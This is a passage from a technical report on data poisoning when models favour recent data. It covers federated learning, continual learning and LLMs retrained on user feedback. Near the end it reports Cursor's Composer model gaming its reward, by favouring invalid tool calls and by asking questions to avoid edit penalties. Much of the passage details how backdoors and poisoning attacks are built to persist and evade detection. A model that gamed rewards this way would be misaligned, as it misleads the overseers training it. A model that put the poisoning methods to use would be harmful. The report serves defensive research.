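Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, caps the size of any single update. The fall to 27.66% happened with a fairly loose cap of 10. With a cap of 1, a poisoned batch did no measurable harm to an unprepared model, which stayed at 83.39%, but a prepared model still fell to 69.54%. A cap of 0.1 kept the prepared model at 80.98%, but tight caps also slow learning from legitimate data.

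Preparation also helped an attacker who could make only slight changes to training images, rather than alter the updates directly. Under one limit on the size of those changes, a poisoned batch cut accuracy by 2.5 percentage points without preparation and by 8.9 with it. A drop of 11.1 points also required changing a setting of the training algorithm, which someone who only supplies images couldn't do. In other runs, an attacker who controlled a tenth of each batch cut accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 12.0 for one who controlled the whole batch.

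In all these runs the trigger came straight after the preparation. If honest updates arrived in between, they might move the model out of its fragile state, and a model that forgets quickly might recover sooner. The experiments don't show how long the fragility would last.

### Shared models and stale updates

In the simplest form of federated learning, a server updates the shared model only after every selected device has trained on its own data and reported back, so each update has to wait for the slowest device. Asynchronous federated learning avoids this wait by updating the shared model as soon as any device reports.

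The drawback is that some results are out of date when they arrive. Suppose a phone downloads version 100 of the model, and the server has reached version 108 by the time the phone sends back its work. The phone's update has a staleness of 8, the number of times the shared model has been updated since the phone downloaded it. The phone computed its update for version 100, so the update may not improve version 108.

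Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Asynchronous Federated Optimization*, proposed giving such updates less weight. Their server mixes each submitted model into the shared one:

new shared model = (1 − weight) × old shared model + weight × submitted model

One of their rules for the weight is:

weight = α(1 + staleness)^−a

The number α is the weight of a perfectly fresh update, and a sets how quickly the weight falls with staleness. They used a = 0.5 in their tests. If α is 0.6, for example, a fresh update gets 0.6 and the phone's update gets 0.6/√9, or 0.2. Another of their rules gives full weight up to a chosen staleness and reduces it sharply after that. In simulations with 100 devices, none of them malicious, discounting stale updates made training more stable and improved the final accuracy.

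This is a form of recency weighting, but staleness doesn't measure the age of the data. A phone that trains on five-year-old photographs gets full weight if it responds promptly, and a slow connection reduces the weight even when the photographs were taken this morning. The discount also doesn't depend on the content of the update. *FedPSA* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods still rely on the version gap alone, so two updates with the same gap get the same weight however differently they would affect the model. Its alternative compares the behaviour of the submitted and shared models, and aims to improve accuracy rather than stop attackers.

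Xie and colleagues' mixing rule is the same exponentially weighted average, applied to whole models instead of star ratings. This does little harm when a device is honest, because it submits a slightly improved copy of a recent shared model, but a malicious device can submit anything. At a weight of 0.6, one fresh submission moves the shared model 60% of the way to the attacker's model, and two in a row move it 84% of the way. *Zeno++* (2019) warns that because no schedule makes the devices take turns, malicious updates can arrive one after another and overwhelm the server, even if fewer than half of the devices are malicious.

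Recovery is also less certain than on the ratings site, where new honest ratings don't depend on the fake ones. Honest devices download the poisoned model and train from it, so their updates remove the damage only if training on their own data corrects it.

### What speed is worth to an attacker

A fast client gains influence because it sends more updates and each one is fresher. Ma, Tu and colleagues (2024) derived the relationship between the two in *FedStaleWeight*. If a client sends a fraction p of all updates, and the server changes the model after every one, the client's average staleness is 1/p − 1. At that staleness, the discount rule with a = 0.5 multiplies the weight of each update by roughly √p.

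Suppose nine honest clients each send one update an hour and a malicious client sends nine. The malicious client is one of ten participants but supplies half of the updates. Its average staleness is 1, compared with 17 for each honest client. With α = 0.6, its updates get a weight of about 0.42 and theirs get about 0.14. Over an hour, the malicious client therefore receives 75% of the total weight:

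| Arrangement | Malicious client's share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| All ten clients equally fast | 10% |
| Malicious client nine times as fast, no discount | 50% |
| Malicious client nine times as fast, with the discount | 75% |

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that malicious clients which keep up with the fastest honest ones have the lowest staleness, so a server that discounts stale updates doesn't reduce their weight. This speed may be easy to reach, because a client that doesn't train honestly can skip most of the work. Slow malicious clients report rarely, and the discount reduces the weight of their updates. Whether the discount helps or harms security therefore depends on which clients the attacker controls.

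The increase from 50% to 75% is calculated from the formula and measures a share of the weight, not damage. Measuring the damage would require running the same attack with and without the discount. None of these experiments does that. Xie and colleagues compared training with and without the discount but included no attackers, and the main test of defences described below ran its attacks without the discount.

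Ma and colleagues proposed giving stale updates more weight instead of discounting them, to offset how rarely slow clients report. Their reason was fairness. Owners of slow devices often have different data from owners of fast ones, so a model trained mostly on updates from fast devices learns too little from the rest. In the example, this weighting would bring the malicious client back to about 10%.

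Giving late updates extra weight also gives clients a reason to report late on purpose. Ma and colleagues showed that, when there are many clients, one that slows down loses more influence from sending fewer updates than it gains from their extra weight. At best, it could be the only contributor to a single update of the shared model. This net loss removes the incentive for a client that wants influence over the whole of training. The result is less reassuring against a burst attack, which may need only one large push at the right moment.

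### Defences when updates arrive one at a time

Many defences for federated learning compare all the updates from one round and discard the outliers or limit their influence. When updates arrive one at a time, the server has no others from the same round to compare them with.

A server can wait for a small group of updates instead of waiting for every client. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) describes a system called Catalyst that does this, then clusters similar updates and keeps the largest cluster. This works as long as honest updates form that cluster. A burst of updates from malicious clients could threaten this defense if it made up most of one group, even if those clients were a small minority overall.

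Another approach is to remember what each client sent before. In *Weight for Robustness*, Dahan and Levy (2025) argue that the number of malicious updates matters more in an asynchronous system than the number of malicious clients. Their server stores each client's latest contribution and weights it by the number of updates that client has sent. It then combines the contributions with a robust rule such as a weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Their guarantee holds if malicious updates always make up less than half of the running total.

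The experiments used image classifiers with 17 clients, eight of them malicious. The fastest client was 289 times as likely to report at any moment as the slowest, and malicious updates made up 30% or 40% of the total. The weighted rules, which account for how much each client has contributed, gave higher accuracy than the unweighted ones.

When clients are weighted by their whole record, an attacker who arrives late needs many updates to gain much weight, because the earlier honest updates still count. If honest clients have sent 10,000 updates, a newcomer who sends 3,000 in a day has 23% of the weight. A burst at the very beginning could break the guarantee because there are no earlier updates to dilute it. The theory also assumes that the data comes from an unchanging source, so it doesn't show how well the method would follow concept drift.

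Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, tested a defence against a much wider range of attacks. It has three parts:

- **A filter.** When a client reports, the server compares how much the client's update has changed since its previous one with how much the shared model has changed. It rejects the update if this ratio is above the 80th percentile of all the ratios recorded so far.
- **Estimates.** The server predicts what every other client would have sent, using their past updates and the recent movement of the model.
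- **A median.** For each parameter, the server takes the median of the estimates and the new update, if the filter accepted it.

They tried ten attacks on five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. Five of the attacks aimed at general damage and five planted backdoors. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, with 50 clients:

| Attack | Error, no defence | Error, SecureAFL | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, SecureAFL |
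|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 23% | – | – |
| Random noise | 80% | 30% | – | – |
| Attack adapted to the defence | 86% | 35% | – | – |
| Scaled-up backdoor updates | 85% | 29% | 100% | 3% |
| Backdoor split among clients | 86% | 26% | 100% | 5% |

Zeno++ did better than SecureAFL against the adapted attack on CIFAR-10, with an error of 32%, but it needs a set of trusted examples on the server, which many operators don't have.

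All three parts of SecureAFL were necessary. On Fashion-MNIST, the adapted attack left the full system with an error of 18%. Replacing the median with an ordinary average raised the error to 35%, and removing either the filter or the estimates raised it to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The full system's error also stayed low when Gao and colleagues raised the maximum delay from 5 versions to 50.

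The design should limit a fast client's advantage, because each client has only one entry in the median however often it reports. The filter offers less protection, because its threshold depends on the ratios from all past updates and a fast client would supply many of them.

Gao and colleagues didn't test either point. In their simulation, the server picked a client and its delay at random in every round, so malicious clients were no faster than honest ones. The attacks also began in the first round and never stopped. The results are good evidence that the defence can withstand steady poisoning from a fixed minority of clients, but they don't show how it would handle a sudden burst after months of normal behaviour. *FedHAN* (2025) adds that the shared model may already be badly damaged by the time a server identifies the malicious clients, so the operator also needs a way to repair it.

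## Neural networks trained on one task after another

In the gradient experiments described so far, the learner had the same task throughout. Research on continual learning covers a harder case, in which a network learns a series of tasks, such as recognising one group of objects and then another, without revisiting most of the old training data. Training on the latest task can erase earlier skills, so someone who controls the data for one task may damage skills the network learned from clean data.

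### How a network forgets without a forgetting rule

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, divided the MNIST digits into five tasks, starting with the 0s and 1s, then the 2s and 3s, and so on. They trained a network for 100 passes on each task in turn. Each time they moved to the next task, the network's accuracy on the previous pair of digits quickly dropped to 0%.

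This happens because the loss function measures error only on the current examples. A standard classifier scores each label and converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, each training step lowers the score of every wrong label in proportion to the probability the network gives it. During the second task, the labels 0 and 1 are wrong for every image, so each step lowers their scores and none raises them. The network soon labels even a clearly written 0 as a 2 or a 3.

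Catastrophic forgetting is therefore an unintended form of recency weighting. An old skill lasts as long as new training doesn't change the weights it depends on, whereas an observation in a weighted average fades at a fixed rate. Many experiments give each task its own output layer and tell the network which task an image belongs to. New training can then disturb old tasks only through shared layers, and forgetting is much milder.

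Most real data streams are also milder than experiments with completely separate tasks. A spam filter sees both spam and legitimate mail every week, so its training never steadily suppresses either label. For a model like that, the experiments are closer to a worst case than to what would likely happen.

### Penalties and replay

One common remedy makes it costly to change the weights that matter most. After each task, the training program estimates how important each weight is to what the network has learned, and then trains on the next task with an extra term:

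total loss = loss on the new task + strength × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best-known method of this kind. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) instead penalises changes in the network's outputs. It records the old network's outputs for the new images and trains the updated network to keep giving similar outputs for the old classes. A strong penalty protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

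The other main remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. The operator can store a small sample of real examples or train a second network, a generator, to produce imitations of them. Some systems also add a new module for each task and freeze the old ones.

These remedies reduce the influence of the latest data, but *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can all preserve an attack along with the legitimate skills. A penalty protects any backdoor already in the important weights. A contaminated memory repeatedly trains the network on the same poison, and a frozen module keeps whatever it learned. With replay, an attacker can also target the generator and the program that picks which stored examples to use.

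### Spoiling a single task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, tested an attacker who supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks. The attacker applies ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, and leaves the labels correct. In the version the researchers call "bait", the attacker corrupts every image in half of the task's classes. The network can then tell those classes apart by the blur and has less reason to learn what the objects look like.

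They split CIFAR-10's ten classes into five tasks of two and poisoned the third task. Corrupting one class meant altering 10% of all the images. They ran the same attack on a network that learned the tasks in order with LwF and on one that trained on all the classes together:

| Training | Earlier classes | Poisoned task's classes | Later classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
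| All together, bait | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| One task at a time, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| One task at a time, bait | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The poison harmed only the poisoned task when the network was trained on all the tasks together, but training on them in sequence spread the damage to classes the attacker never touched. Few experiments keep the poison the same and change only the training arrangement, so this is some of the best evidence that sequential training itself makes poisoning worse. However, the experiment compares two extremes and doesn't show how much a mild preference for recent data would matter.

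The choice of LwF probably contributed. Its only record of the old classes is how the previous network responds to the new images, and corrupted images make that record less useful.

The attack was less effective in other settings. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, Pawlak and colleagues used a first task of 50 classes, then five tasks of ten classes each. Bait corrupted 5% of all images and cut overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9% with LwF, but only from 33.9% to 31.8% with EWC. The attacker also needed nearly complete control of the chosen classes, since corrupting 80% of their images instead of all of them made the attack much weaker.

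On CIFAR-10, poisoning the first task did by far the most damage, more than poisoning the most recent one, because the network then struggled to learn useful patterns later on. The researchers consider this less of a practical threat, since operators usually have more control over the first task than over later ones. Making LwF's penalty ten times as strong reduced the drop on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 but increased the drop on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1.

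An operator could easily miss the attack. The validation images, which measure accuracy during training, usually come from the same supplier as the training images, and a network that has learned to use blur does reasonably well on more blurred images. Pawlak and colleagues therefore proposed monitoring the network's internal responses. The operator saves a checkpoint before each task, trains on the task, and measures how much the network's responses to that task's images have changed, adding up the change layer by layer. The total rises more steeply after a poisoned task. The operator sets a threshold using an early task that they assume is clean. If a later task exceeds the threshold, the operator restores the checkpoint and skips that task.

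In a test where 8% of the tasks were poisoned, this detector caught 80% of the attacks that corrupted a whole task and 60% of the bait attacks. It classified 92.3% and 86.2% of all tasks correctly, respectively, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. The figures imply false alarms on about 7% and 12% of the clean tasks. In a sequence of 100 tasks with eight bait attacks, the operator would catch about five of them and throw away about 11 clean tasks that the network was meant to learn. Saving checkpoints is useful and takes few resources, but this detector makes too many mistakes to be the only basis for going back to one.

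### Attackers who can see the weights

An attacker who can read the model's weights can choose the changes to the data far more precisely. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has the current weights and the data for the next task, but who does not have the earlier data or know which continual-learning method the operator uses.

The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old training images by searching for images that the network confidently assigns to each old class. The attacker then calculates small changes to the new task's images so that training on them increases the network's errors on the substitutes. The "reckless" version of the attack is designed only to cause forgetting. The "cautious" version is also meant to keep accuracy high on the new task, in case the operator checks it.

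The researchers divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, each with its own output layer, and altered every image in the last task, or 10% of all the data. With EWC, and with changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Images in the last task | Average change in accuracy on earlier tasks | Accuracy on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 points | 68.3% |
| Random noise | −12.2 points | 57.5% |
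| Cautious attack | −24.7 points | 42.2% |
| Reckless attack | −29.1 points | 25.5% |

A limit of 0.3 allows quite large changes, and even random noise of that size did harm. With a limit of 0.1, random noise caused no extra forgetting, while the reckless attack still lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by 12.6 points. Even the cautious attack lowered accuracy on the new task from 68% to 42%, which might well alert an operator who knew what accuracy to expect.

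Deleting the old data gave no protection, because the reconstructed images worked as well for the attacker as the real ones. Strengthening the penalty helped slightly but reduced the network's overall performance so much that Abbasi and colleagues ruled it out as an efficient defence.

One of their experiments bears more directly on recency. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and measured forgetting right after poisoning the 10th, 15th or 20th. The attack caused 16.1 points of forgetting beyond the normal amount at the 10th task and 11.9 points at the 20th. Between those two tasks, the poisoned share of all the data seen so far halved, from 10% to 5%, but the damage fell by only about a quarter. In an equal-weight average the damage would have halved too, so a longer clean history protected the network less than it would protect an average. The measurements stop at the poisoned task, so they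 don't show how long the damage lasted.

With replay from a memory of 1,000 images, the attack increased forgetting by about 4 points, from 18.9 to 23.1, compared with 24 points under EWC. This comparison is rough because the replay experiments used a single output layer for all the tasks, which made forgetting worse even without the attack. The attack still reduced accuracy on the new task from 71.2% to 53.8%.

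### Turning replay against the learner

Replay with a generator has its own weakness, which Kang, Shi and Zhang exploited. Their attacker can alter the current task's data but has no access to the operator's classifier or generator, so the attacker trains substitutes and uses them to work out what to change. The attacker wants the network to learn the current task well and then forget it while learning the next one.

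The attacker takes some of the images, adds a different faint pattern to each and gives them wrong labels. The classifier learns to treat patterned images as exceptions, so it still does well on clean ones. The generator also learns that some images go with the wrong label, but it tends to lose the patterns that marked them. When the next task begins, the generator produces mislabelled images with nothing to mark them as exceptions, and the classifier learns the errors as if they applied to ordinary images.

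In the main test on MNIST, 25% of each task's images had a pattern and a wrong label. Another 15% had a pattern made for a different image and kept their correct label, which taught the classifier to react only to matching patterns. Accuracy on each current task stayed near 100%, but accuracy on past tasks, which replay had kept high without the attack, fell to around 25%. When each type of altered image made up 5% of the data, past accuracy stayed above 70%. On CIFAR-10, the attack eliminated the benefit of replay, and past accuracy fell to 0%. A filter that removed unusual-looking generated images helped a little on MNIST, but past accuracy still ended below 50%.

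This attack does its damage only after the operator has moved on to a later task and no longer has the original data. As with Pang and colleagues' attack, which builds up unnoticed, inspecting the latest batch wouldn't reveal the cause.

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) showed that an attacker may not need to alter any data. It studied an insider who controls only which stored examples the network replays. The insider can't change the images, labels or model, must replay the usual number of examples, and must keep the mix of classes within a set distance of normal in case someone checks the logs. Within those limits, the insider uses the errors the system already records to favour the examples most likely to increase forgetting.

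They used a memory of 500 images and averaged five runs. The table gives final accuracy for basic replay and for ER-ACE, a variant that limits how far new classes disturb old ones:

| Dataset | Basic replay, normal | Basic replay, attacked | ER-ACE, normal | ER-ACE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 65.2% | 34.2% |
| CORe50 | 55.4% | 32.5% | 68.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 44.2% | 23.3% |
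| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 23.5% | 13.1% |

None of the training data in these runs was poisoned. The attack made rehearsal less effective at preventing forgetting while the model trained normally on the newest task. In most runs, 95% of the batches used no more than about 5% of the allowed deviation in class mix, so the mix hardly changed. Much of the damage may therefore have come from which examples the insider picked within each class, which a check on class counts wouldn't reveal. Logging the individual examples and comparing them with a random draw would be a more direct check, though Sharshar and colleagues based their limits on class counts and the replay rate.

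### Blocking a skill before the network learns it

Most attacks on continual learning try to make the network forget. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, instead try to stop it from learning something new. They give the example of a cancer detector that has to learn new types of cancer as researchers discover them. An attacker who corrupts one update might prevent the detector from learning the next type properly, even if the data for that type is clean.

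They tested six attacks in 4,480 runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one class per task. The simplest attack gives the images in one task the label of a class that the network hasn't been trained on yet. When the real class arrives, the network already associates its label with the earlier images. On MNIST, this cut accuracy on the later class by up to 62 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it cut accuracy by up to 40% for a method that adds a new module for each task. The attacker has to know a future label and relabel a whole task, which is a tenth of the training data. A person looking at the images would notice the wrong labels immediately.

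Another attack keeps the labels but replaces one task's images with images of a later class. On MNIST, the largest drop, 60 points, came from poisoning the first task to block learning of the last. The attack was weaker when the two tasks were close together in the sequence, the opposite of what one would expect if recent data always had the most influence. Kluss and Bunzel didn't vary the order of the classes, so some of the pattern may be due to which digits came first and last.

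Subtler attacks used the model's own gradients to alter the images slightly. When the attacker altered a class's own training images, the network often failed to learn that class at all. Changing fewer than half of the 5,000 images could bring accuracy on clean test images close to zero, even for the method that normally scored above 80%. When the attacker instead altered an earlier task to block a later one, the results were mixed. One such attack left accuracy about the same for one of the three learning methods and raised it in five of eight cases for another. Crude changes to the data can clearly block a future skill, but the evidence that an attacker can do it discreetly is weak.

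### Why clean training may not wash out a backdoor

In the ratings example, later honest data gradually pulled the average back to the truth. A network often recovers from ordinary errors in the same way. If poison has taught it to mistake cats for dogs, later pictures of cats produce large errors, and each training step reduces them.

A backdoor produces no such errors, because its trigger doesn't appear in clean data. In the linear classifier from the previous section, the gradient for a weight is the prediction error multiplied by the value of that weight's feature. If the trigger is a feature whose value is zero in every clean example, the gradient for its weight is also zero on every clean example. An ordinary regulariser would still shrink the backdoor slowly, but a continual-learning penalty pulls each weight towards its previous value, so it would leave the backdoor unchanged.

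In a deep network, a trigger acts through layers that the network also uses for everything else, and learning a new task can disturb those layers by accident. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether backdoors survive this. Umer, Dawson and Polikar showed in 2020, according to Abbasi and colleagues, that a backdoor planted in one task still worked after the network learned new ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors were ineffective in this setting because weight changes during later tasks weakened them.

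The same paper then introduced two backdoors designed to last. The Blind Task Backdoor subtly changes how the training program calculates the loss in every task. The Latent Task Backdoor needs access to only one task and places the backdoor in the parts of the network that change least. Both remained highly effective as the model kept learning, across several triggers and continual-learning methods, and both evaded existing detectors. Sharshar and colleagues report that the poisoned share in these attacks was about 4%. A backdoor's lifetime therefore depends more on whether later training changes the weights that carry it than on how much clean data follows.

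Lin and colleagues tried the Latent Task Backdoor against standard continual-learning methods, alongside an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger. For four of those methods, the share of triggered images that produced the attacker's chosen label was:

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13–52% | 1–45% | 1–28% |
| Latent Task Backdoor | 9–25% | 11–42% | 20–68% |

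With all four methods, the specialised backdoor did better on Tiny-ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10. These were single runs in which the attacker poisoned some of the data in every task, so they don't measure how long the effect of one poisoned task lasts. They suggest that the advantage of a "persistent" backdoor varies a lot with the data and the learning method.

Replay can carry a backdoor into a network that never saw the original poison. Kang, Shi and Zhang put a fixed white square on a quarter of the MNIST images, gave those images wrong labels, and trained a generator on the result. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the generator's output, and the square still worked as a trigger 100% of the time. The faint patterns from their main attack, which the generator tended to lose, did not work as triggers on the new classifier. When a generator drops a trigger, the network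 learns plain errors instead of a backdoor.

Removing the poison before the network learns from it is safer, particularly if the operator will freeze the part that does the learning. Lin and colleagues designed a defence for networks that add a module for each task. A large, frozen pretrained network converts each image into a list of features, which the defence uses to divide the images in each class into two clusters. Images that share a trigger tend to resemble one another, so the defence normally treats the tighter cluster as suspicious and trains the new module on the other. If the clusters are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large, it keeps all the images, on the assumption that the class simply contains two kinds.

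The defence then tries to recover some of the suspicious images. The existing modules propose a new label for each one, and the defence keeps the image only if training on it with that label would change the classifier in much the same direction as a typical clean example of the class would. Lin and colleagues report that their system beat standard continual-learning methods on both current and earlier tasks. Their mathematical guarantee requires poisoned and clean images to form well-separated groups. An attacker who gave every image a different pattern, as in the attack on generative replay, might avoid creating a tight cluster, though this is an inference from the design.

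### A game between attacker and defender

Each of these experiments tests a particular attack against particular methods. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked which attacks any penalty-based method could withstand. They describe a game over T tasks. In each task, the attacker, who knows the current model and dataset, can alter the data by a limited amount to make the model's error as large as possible. The defender tries to keep the error small by choosing the penalty, which sets how far and in which directions the weights can move.

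The defender succeeds if the error beyond the unavoidable minimum shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. Hu and Duan make this easier by assuming that all the tasks follow the same pattern, with no concept drift. The outcome depends on three properties of the attack:

- **Frequency.** A frequent attack poisons a constant share of the tasks, however many there are. An infrequent one poisons a fixed number.
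- **Size.** An unbounded attack may make changes whose average squared size grows at least as fast as the number of tasks.
- **Shift.** A shifted attack moves the data in a consistent direction. An unshifted one adds noise that averages out to zero.

| Attack | Can the defender guarantee that the error shrinks to zero? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted, even if bounded | No |
| Frequent and unbounded, shifted or not | No |
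| Infrequent, even if unbounded | Yes, by detecting and discarding poisoned tasks |
| Frequent, bounded and unshifted | Yes, with a suitable penalty |

The proof of the impossibility result needs only a model with a single weight, which tries to estimate one number. Each task supplies a noisy measurement of it. With a penalty of strength h, the update becomes:

new estimate = c × old estimate + (1 − c) × measurement, where c = h/(1 + h)

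This is the weighted average from earlier in the report, except that the defender can change c from task to task. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every measurement. After T tasks, the expected error is:

error = Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T) × (starting error − Δ)

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the error settles at Δ. Otherwise, the model always keeps some of its starting error and would fail even without an attacker. No choice of memory length avoids both problems. Whether it weights recent data more heavily or treats all data equally, the model can't distinguish a constant shift in every measurement from a different true value. By the same formula, an attacker who shifted one in ten measurements, evenly spread, would leave an error of about Δ/10.

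The proof for frequent, unbounded noise depends on memory. Noise with variance M adds M times the sum of the squared weights to the expected squared error. That sum is smallest, at 1/T, when the weights are equal, so noise whose variance grows in proportion to T can keep the error from vanishing. With a constant c, the sum instead settles at (1 − c)/(1 + c), which for c = 0.9 is about 0.053, compared with 0.001 for equal weights over 1,000 tasks. The same noise would add about 50 times as much expected squared error to the recency-weighted model, and more data would never reduce it.

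The theorem shows that for some problems no penalty can guarantee the error will vanish, though the remaining error could be small if Δ is small. It doesn't cover replay, or an operator who can check data against a trusted source.

Under this theory, a slow attack that affects a constant share of tasks is harder to defend against than a burst that affects a fixed number, because the slow attack counts as frequent and the burst as infrequent. But the theory covers only the model's final state, not the damage a burst does before the model recovers.

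Hu and Duan defend against infrequent attacks by looking for unusual jumps in the weights. A single jump could come from a poisoned task or from a clean task correcting earlier poison, so they combine the last two updates into a score, cancelling the influence of everything before them. They then compare this score with recent ones. If it is too high, the defender discards both tasks, since the score doesn't show which one was poisoned.

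For linear models in which the attacker alters only the labels, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. If K doubles, T must quadruple to keep the same bound. The guarantee also relies on a penalty that grows as data accumulates. In the single-weight case, this penalty makes c almost exactly (t − 1)/t at task t, which weights all tasks about equally. The proof therefore covers a learner without recency weighting, which would adapt to real drift more and more slowly.

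In experiments with 100 tasks, ten of them poisoned, the method detected every attack, both on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained network and on CIFAR-10 with a network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks, even though the defender discarded the flagged tasks. Monitoring accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect the attacks on CIFAR-100, because accuracy stayed fairly stable even without the defence.

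When nearly every task contains some poison, discarding the poisoned tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. For frequent, bounded noise, Hu and Duan adjust the penalty separately for each direction in which the weights can move. They make the model less responsive in the directions where noise would affect it most, so the attacker gains less by concentrating noise there. This sped up learning under attack on CIFAR-100.

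The same experiments included iCaRL, a replay method. It did better than EWC against occasional shifts because its clean stored examples kept the network from drifting. Under frequent noise it did significantly worse than the penalty-based methods, since nothing limited how far each poisoned task could move the weights.

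## Language models retrained on user feedback

In most of the continual-learning experiments, the attacker supplied the images or labels for a whole task. A chatbot user has much less control, because they can only write requests and react to the answers. But some developers train models on those reactions, which gives users a small influence over the next version.

Developers have good reason to want user feedback, because it can help models correct their mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the faulty answers with and without them. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. A third model, acting as a judge, often missed the improvement. When only the revision based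 on feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are rough, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. Still, they suggest that an automated judge can't simply replace users.

For some tasks, a developer can score answers by a fixed rule instead of by opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this kind of training has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. A coding model that also learns from live users loses some of this protection.

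### A new version every five hours

Cursor makes a programming tool in which its Composer model writes and edits code. In March 2026 the company described how it trained Composer on its customers' work using a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor first used the method on Tab, its autocomplete model.

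Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's sessions with the current checkpoint and converts their reactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, tests the updated model for significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. Each cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons, this training raised the rate at which Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

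Fast retraining keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that users were reacting to answers from the same version that is now being trained. Suppose version 12 explains too much, users complain, and version 13 explains less. Training version 13 on the complaints about version 12 would push it to explain even less, perhaps until users could not follow its answers. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data increases the risk of such overshoot.

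In effect, the loop has a sliding window of about five hours. A single user has little influence even in a window this short if it contains a lot of data, and Cursor needs large batches because the reward signal is noisy. As a hypothetical example, if a cycle uses 5 billion tokens and an average interaction takes 20,000, the cycle covers 250,000 interactions, and a busy user with 50 interactions supplies 0.02% of them. An attacker with 25,000 interactions would supply 10% of that cycle but only 0.07% of the data from 30 days, so the short window multiplies the attacker's share by 144. Producing that many interactions within five hours would take about 500 equally busy Sybil accounts.

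Cursor was also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. If each version learned mainly from one organisation's staff, each person would contribute a larger share of its training data.

How long a poisoned update caused harm would depend on whether honest users noticed the problem. If the update made Composer worse at common tasks, users would react badly, and the next training cycle would reverse the change within hours. A security flaw that didn't stop the code from working might draw no complaints, and users might keep the faulty edit. A backdoor with a rare trigger would hardly ever activate in an honest user's session. These are inferences from the design, since Jackson and colleagues describe no experiment with an attacker.

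It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but doesn't mention live feedback. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* covers the first Grok model that the two companies trained together. SpaceX later completed its purchase of Cursor, according to Cursor's announcement. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November 2026.

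*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites documented cases of other companies repeatedly deploying models and retraining them on user feedback, and notes that recommender systems routinely work this way.

### Two loopholes that nobody planted

Composer's live training went wrong at least twice without an attacker. The model calls tools to do things like read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. A failed task could receive a negative reward, but a discarded example received no reward, so training favoured invalid calls on tasks Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

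The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of editing. Composer began doing this when edits were risky, and its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had done nothing. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

In both cases, the loop turned a small flaw in the reward calculation into a change in the model's behaviour. These cases are weaker evidence about poisoning, because each flaw applied to everyone's data, while an attacker would control only part of it. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such failures easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw gets a higher score, but real users trying to finish their work react badly. This helps only with failures that users can see.

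### What an ordinary user can teach a model

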